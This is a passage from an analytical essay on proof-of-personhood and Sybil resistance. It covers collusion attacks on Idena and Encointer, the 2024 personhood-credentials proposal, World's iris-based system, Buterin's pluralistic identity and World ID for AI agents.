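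The formula may even overestimate how many helpers the attacker needs, because it assumes that he skips half of each kind of meeting. If meetings between fake identities, which need no helpers, count towards the required 50%, he needs only 400 helpers at the start, and none once half of all identities are fake.

Larger groups remove most of the pairing advantage at first. If a tenth of all identities are fake, the chance that the other three members of a fake's group of four are also fake is 0.1^3, or 0.1%. (A footnote in the preprint gives .01%, which is ten times too low.) The saving from skipped meetings does not depend on group size.

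The rules of the real projects weaken the argument further. In the design that Brenzikofer set out in *Encointer* (2019) and later revised, groups have between three and twelve members, and only people who attend a round receive that round's income, so an attacker earns nothing from a skipped meeting. People without a recent record of attendance may make up at most a quarter of each group. This limit slows down both fakes and honest newcomers. A community would need about 40 rounds to reach a million members, or four and a half years at one round every 41 days. But Brenzikofer assumes that most of the established members at every meeting are honest, and doesn't prove that the system is secure even under that assumption.

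Idena gives each user six puzzles by different authors to solve within two minutes, instead of pairing people, according to its description of the protocol. Colluding users can share the answers to puzzles they wrote. In a thread on an Ethereum research forum, *Can anyone come up with attacks for Idena?*, one participant calculated that 100 colluders in a network of 1,000 would know a tenth of the answers and could add about 10 fake accounts, then 11 in the next round. On those assumptions, the total levels off at about 111 accounts, and further growth requires more real people. Another participant replied that colluders could also share answers during the session, so about a quarter of the network, or perhaps 16% if they solved puzzles quickly, could reach the one-third share needed to disrupt it.

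### What happened in Idena and Encointer

Operators did take over much of Idena by hiring helpers, but not through the runaway saving that Ford described. In *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) traced payments between accounts from the network's launch in August 2019 until May 2022. By then 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts and almost half of the rewards, and three of them controlled 19% of the accounts. The researchers conclude that in most cases the operators paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the secret keys to those people's accounts. One Russian operator admitted to finding more than 500 such people, and an Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid accounts.

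The arrangement was profitable because wages were low. An account typically earned $14 per round for about 15 minutes' work, while Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Their claim that the hired people didn't understand what they were giving up is partly an inference, based on payment patterns, the absence of public complaints and admissions by operators who ran about 14% of the accounts.

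Most of these accounts seem to have had a real person behind them. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts in this period, and estimate from anecdotes that a few unusually quick people managed two accounts, or very rarely three. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so they have an interest in claiming that the puzzles worked, though hardly any in the rest of their findings. In Ford's pairing model, an attacker could maintain 6,000 of 15,000 identities with 1,800 people. Idena's operators apparently needed nearly one person per account, so by Ford's definition this was a coercion attack rather than a Sybil attack.

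An operator could also hire people to attend pseudonym parties. Idena had no booth for printing fake tokens, but fake tokens protect votes better than they protect money. A vote buyer can't tell whether the system has discarded the vote he bought, whereas an operator who wants a basic income will notice if none arrives. If a community used the same token for income and voting, a vote buyer could find out whether a token was real by waiting for the payment.

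In March 2021 Idena limited the operators' political power in another way, by letting accounts join openly declared pools that each had a single vote. By May 2022 the large pools held about 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes, while people on their own held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. The rule kept the operators from dominating decisions, but it gave up one person, one vote. The network then moved to a system partway between proof of personhood and proof of stake.

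AI may since have removed the need to hire anyone. Idena's puzzles show four pictures in two different orders and ask which order tells a story. *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (Plesner, Kuzhagaliyev and Wattenhofer, 2025) tested AI on puzzles from the network's early rounds. The best single model got 77.9% right and a combination of 15 models got 85.2%, compared with 95.3% for humans. Idena's "Verified" status, which carries a vote, requires 75%, and its "Human" status requires 92%. The models tested were from the GPT-4 generation, which is now long out of date. Idena began adding visual noise to its pictures in August 2022 to hinder AI, but a puzzle that people can solve in seconds is a weak way to decide who can vote. Idena status stopped counting towards Human Passport's score of how likely an account is to belong to a unique person in January 2026, according to the service's support page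 *Idena Stamp (Retired)*.

Encointer's meetings are harder for software to attend, but they have not yet faced a serious attacker. In *Creating a Local Means of Exchange for African Entrepreneurs*, El Bay and Mwaselela (2026) describe Nyota, a community currency in Dar es Salaam that they help to run. Its members meet every ten days and receive about $2.50 each time, mostly in local currency. Nyota had almost 100 participants within months of its launch in September 2023. Encointer reported just over 100 active members in a funding request for the first half of 2025, and still "more than 100" in February 2026. A takeover of the kind Ford predicts would have increased membership sharply, but Nyota is a weak test of that prediction because many members of such a small community probably know each other and the sums are too small to attract an outside operator. The design also doesn't try to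 stop operators from hiring attendees. Brenzikofer reasons that hired attendees don't affect how much money the system issues, since each is a real person who collects one income. That reasoning works for a currency, but attending Nyota's meetings also gives members a vote on how to use the community's reserve, so an operator with 50 hired attendees would control 50 people's votes.

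## Personhood credentials since 2024, judged by Ford's four criteria

Ford accepts that self-sovereign identity, the wallet of signed facts, works well for yes-or-no questions such as whether a customer is an adult. Voting is harder because a website must also check whether a person has already voted from another wallet, and it can't do that using a fact that billions of people share, such as being over 18. To show that she is unique, Ford argues, a voter would have to reveal details such as her name, birthplace and identity number, giving the website the same data as a passport office. If she lost her phone, she would need her old documents to restore the wallet, and someone could still bribe or threaten her into using it.

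Cryptocurrency developers faced the same problem. The technology writer Molly White describes their growing interest in how to ensure, without relying on the state, that a wallet represents a unique individual.

Ford's point about uniqueness assumes that each website has to check for duplicates itself. If one trusted body checked once, the wallet could then prove that its holder had passed without revealing anything else, and no website would need her name.

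### One check for many websites

In 2024, a large group of researchers from many organisations proposed personhood credentials, which would show a website that the holder is a real person without revealing anything else.

"Personhood credentials" (2024) focuses more on the threat from AI than on voting. AI systems were becoming hard to distinguish from people online, and cheap enough to run in large numbers. AI could already solve CAPTCHAs and fake a selfie with a driving licence, while phone numbers and email addresses are easy to collect in bulk. Tools that detect AI-generated text miss accounts that only repost real people's messages. Even crude software can do a lot of damage, as in 2017, when bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator consulting the public on internet rules.

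The group set two requirements. An issuer, such as a government, company or association, should give each person only one credential and make it expire or regularly check that the right person still holds it. The holder should also appear under a different pseudonym on each website, so that nobody can connect her activities even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. In outline, the system would work like this:

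1. A woman gives the issuer evidence that she is a person and has not enrolled before. This could be an identity document, a biometric scan or the word of existing members.
2. Her phone creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys.
3. When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the private key to some entry on that list.
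4. The phone also computes a nullifier, a code derived from her credential and the website's identity. The website stores it so that it can refuse a second sign-up.

The nullifier does the same job as the tags Ford proposed for his tokens. Because her phone generates the private key, the issuer can't compute the nullifier and look her up, as a government could if the wallet derived its tags from passport data alone. An issuer that uses passports can also record that a passport number has been used without recording which key it led to. But if it logs the passport at 10:32 and a new key appears on the list at 10:32, anyone with both records can link the passport to the key.

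The group acknowledged some of Ford's influence. It described personhood credentials as largely the same as the "accountable pseudonyms" of Ford and Strauss, and cited Borge and colleagues on the term "proof of personhood". But it did not cite Ford's 2020 preprint, and it mentioned pseudonym parties only in an appendix, as one way to choose the first trusted members of a network in which people vouch for each other. The group discussed four challenges of its own: equitable access, free expression, checks on power, and robustness to attack and error. These cover much of what Ford means by inclusion, privacy and security, but none corresponds to an equal vote.

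### Three issuers, three votes

The omission matters because the group wants several issuers. With only one, people who distrusted it would have to accept its terms or stay out, and it would gain a great deal of power. But the limit of one credential applies to each issuer separately. A woman who enrols with three issuers has three unrelated keys, which produce three unrelated nullifiers. A forum that accepts all three issuers can't link her accounts, so she could vote three times.

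This hardly matters for stopping bots. If the US regulator had accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one comment per credential, the operators behind those 18 million comments would have needed the credentials of at least six million people. The group reasonably considers three accounts per person a much smaller problem than a hundred.

In a vote, small multiples matter more. Suppose a fraction *f* of voters collect a credential from each of *k* issuers, while everyone else has one. The collectors' share of the votes is

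*k* × *f* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *f*).

| Issuers accepted | Votes held by the 5% of people who collect every credential | Collectors needed to hold half the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% of people |
| 2 | 9.5% | 33% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 25% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 17% |
| 10 | 34.5% | 9% |

The collectors would probably be the people with the most documents, free time and interest in the result, so the extra votes would not cancel out.

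The group suggests two ways to reduce the overlap. A forum could choose issuers that serve different people, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Alternatively, issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check with each other whether someone has already used it. The second method would restore one vote per card, but all the issuers would then exclude anyone without the card, and a person with two cards could still vote twice.

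A federation of pseudonym parties handles this problem better in principle. It can have many independent organisers, who don't have to share any data about attendees. Their shared deadline prevents people from attending more than one party, except across distant time zones. Several credential issuers would need a joint register to prevent people from getting more than one credential.

### What enrolment costs

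Cryptography protects the holder when she uses the credential, but enrolling can expose her. If the issuer asks for a passport, it learns that she has signed up, even if it never learns where she uses the credential. Under a hostile government, that alone could put her in danger.

Better cryptography can reduce what a person has to show. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* describes how the non-profit's engineers spent most of 2025 working on proofs that reveal only the necessary fact from a digital credential. Uploading a picture of an identity document instead leaves a copy that can leak. However, the proofs work only for people who already have a suitable credential.

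The 2024 group cited estimates that about 850 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, have no official identification, and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Issuers that rely on documents therefore fail Ford's inclusion criterion. Biometric issuers could reach nearly everyone, but only by building the kind of searchable database Ford objects to. Networks of friends who vouch for each other need neither documents nor a biometric database, but they exclude people with few connections and can't rule out second accounts. The group's members disagreed about which method to build on.

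Recovery is also difficult. Suppose a woman loses her phone and asks for a new credential. An issuer that protected her privacy by keeping no link between her and her key can't tell which key to cancel. If it gives her a new credential anyway, the old key still works until it expires, so anyone who falsely reports a loss gets a second vote. If it refuses, an honest person is locked out for the same period. The group suggests backup codes or short expiry periods. Short periods make losing a credential similar to losing a PoP token, except that she has to satisfy the issuer again each time.

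### Renting out a credential

A bot can end up using a credential that passed every check at enrolment. The group foresaw "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI. It expects the limit per person to make credentials scarce and therefore expensive.

Separate pseudonyms weaken this deterrent. A woman can rent out her credential for a forum she never visits and keep using it everywhere else. If the forum bans a bot that uses it, she loses only an account she didn't want, so the price could be low. At $14, about what an account in Idena earned per round, a buyer could add 1,000 votes for $14,000. If the forum accepted credentials from three issuers, each person could supply up to three votes, and the buyer would need to find only 334 people.

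The proposal also has no defence against coercion. An issuer could borrow the idea of printing fake credentials alongside the real one, but this works only if the system silently discards the fakes. It could protect a secret ballot but not an ordinary account, because the coercer could identify the real credential by trying to log in with each one.

Personhood credentials also have no equivalent of the headcount at a pseudonym party. If a corrupt issuer with 10 million entries on its list adds 100,000 invented people, outsiders have no crowd to compare the list with. The group recommends independent audits, which could catch this, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

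### World's iris scans

The best-known working system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, co-founded. Buterin (2023), in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, describes its two original aims as proving who is human and giving everyone a basic income. Users look into the Orb, a device about the size of a football. According to the company's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs their eyes and face, and they need to do this only once.

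World had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024. CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the ‘best realistic solution’* reported in June 2025 that World had recently passed 10 million users, which is a lot for a proof of personhood but only about one person in 800 worldwide. Because World is a single issuer and rejects repeat scans, it comes closer to one person, one vote than a system with several issuers. It also holds the kind of power that the 2024 group wanted to divide.

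To find repeat sign-ups, World has to compare irises. Software turns each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two scans of the same eye always differ a little because of lighting and angle, so the system measures how much two codes *x* and *y* disagree:

*d*(*x*, *y*) = number of positions where *x* and *y* differ / length of the code.

For two different eyes, *d* is close to one half, as it would be for two series of coin tosses. It is much lower for two scans of the same eye. If a newcomer's code is close enough to a stored one, the system treats her as already registered.

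Privacy Guides' critical article *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) describes the scan as "hashed" into a unique identifier. But an ordinary cryptographic hash couldn't be used to find duplicates, because changing one bit of the input changes the whole result, and a second scan of the same eye would differ slightly from the first. The system has to keep data that it can compare approximately.

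It can do this without keeping readable codes in one place, by splitting each bit between several organisations. In a simplified version, a 1 becomes the numbers 63 and 38, and a 0 becomes 63 and 37. Sums wrap around to 0 after 99, so the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0. An organisation that holds only the 63 learns nothing about the bit. Using secure multi-party computation, the organisations can calculate with their separate numbers and reveal only whether two codes match.

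World relies on split storage of this kind. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that World creates no central database of individuals and that the company can't read the encrypted records. This answers part of Ford's objection, because a thief who breaks into one organisation gets only random numbers. But Ford objected to a database that somebody can query centrally, and a system must allow such queries to detect repeat sign-ups, however it stores the codes. The organisations could also combine their numbers, now or in 20 years, to reconstruct the iris codes, and people can't change their irises. The 2020 rating of "no" for privacy still looks fair because of the risk of searches, though it now looks too harsh on the risk of theft.

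The Orb also scans each eye before any data is split. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that everything is open source and auditable. Published designs help experts look for flaws, but they can't prove that the Orb in a particular shop follows them. In 2023, Buterin warned that the hardware could contain hidden backdoors.

Regulators have concentrated on how World collects its data. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reported in 2023 that Kenya had suspended the project and that several other countries were investigating it. By 2024 some governments had lifted their restrictions. Critics quoted in the article said that World was essentially bribing people for their biometric data by giving them cryptocurrency to sign up. This also raises a question of equality, because a small payment puts much more pressure on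 a poor person than on a rich one. Consent to the scan may therefore mean different things in different countries.

### Buterin's case against one identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, returned to the subject in a June 2025 essay. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* quotes him as saying that the remaining risks come "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property", so he objects to the goal as well as the methods.

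Crypto News Australia's *Buterin Warns ZK-Wrapped IDs Aren’t Enough, Advocates ‘Pluralistic Identity’ for True Privacy* lists lost pseudonymity, coercion and the exclusion of vulnerable users among Buterin's concerns. If every website allowed only one account per person, someone who now has a professional account and an anonymous one would have to choose between them.

Websites can fix this without giving up one person, one vote. The 2024 group pointed out that a site could allow each credential three accounts that nobody can link to one another. For a poll, the site could ask for a new nullifier based on the poll's name, so the holder could vote only once, whichever account she used. This would suit Ford, who regards alter egos as a basic right as long as each person casts a single vote.

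Coercion is harder to deal with. A person's nullifier for a website has to be the same every time, or it couldn't catch repeat sign-ups. An authority that forces a woman to hand over her private key can therefore compute her nullifier for every website and, with the websites' records, find all her accounts. Zero-knowledge proofs don't protect her once she has given up the key. Expiry limits the damage if her phone deletes the key of each expired token, as it could with Ford's. The authority can then trace only the current period, whereas a credential that lasts for ten years could expose ten years of activity.

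Buterin's alternative is "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates and people can prove themselves in several ways. CryptoSlate quotes him calling it the "best realistic solution". People could turn to another issuer if one excludes or betrays them, and a threatened person could reveal one identity and keep another hidden. But that protection depends on nobody knowing how many identities she has, which conflicts with a democracy's need to count each person only once. Buterin and Ford disagree less about privacy than about whether an equal vote is worth the risk of a system that allows each person only one identity.

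Ford has continued to work in this area. *Identity*, a list of his work on the subject up to December 2025, includes a "privacy-preserving, personhood-based credential system" by Ksandros Apostoli from March 2022, two years before the proposal for personhood credentials. The most recent entries are about coercion-resistant voting. Neither World nor the 2024 proposal appears in any of the titles, although Ford may have discussed them in those works or elsewhere.

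### Banks and AI agents

World has meanwhile moved towards business customers. Its foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October 2026, World launched a package for banks that combines its app, a badge for Zoom video calls and the AI-agent tool AgentKit, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are among the first users.

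The 2024 group had proposed a similar use for agents. A website could accept an AI assistant if a real person stood behind it, and recognise when a hundred assistants belonged to the same person. The group had thanked Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, the company that led World's development, for his contributions, but said it endorsed no particular system. FinWave Japan now names him as president of Tools for Humanity. Linking agents to people makes it easier to hold someone responsible for what the agents do. It would be a poor safeguard for voting, because Ford wants each vote to express the person's own intent, and a credential that admits an agent shows only that a person authorised it at some point.

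The Zoom badge departs further from Ford's idea. Nusca reports that it signals that a caller is both human and the person they claim to be. A bank needs to know the second, because a fraudster who imitates its finance director is also human. But that requires verifying identity, which Ford wanted to keep out of proof of personhood altogether. The financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees who have not yet had their irises scanned, and an employee who would rather not be scanned may find it hard to refuse.
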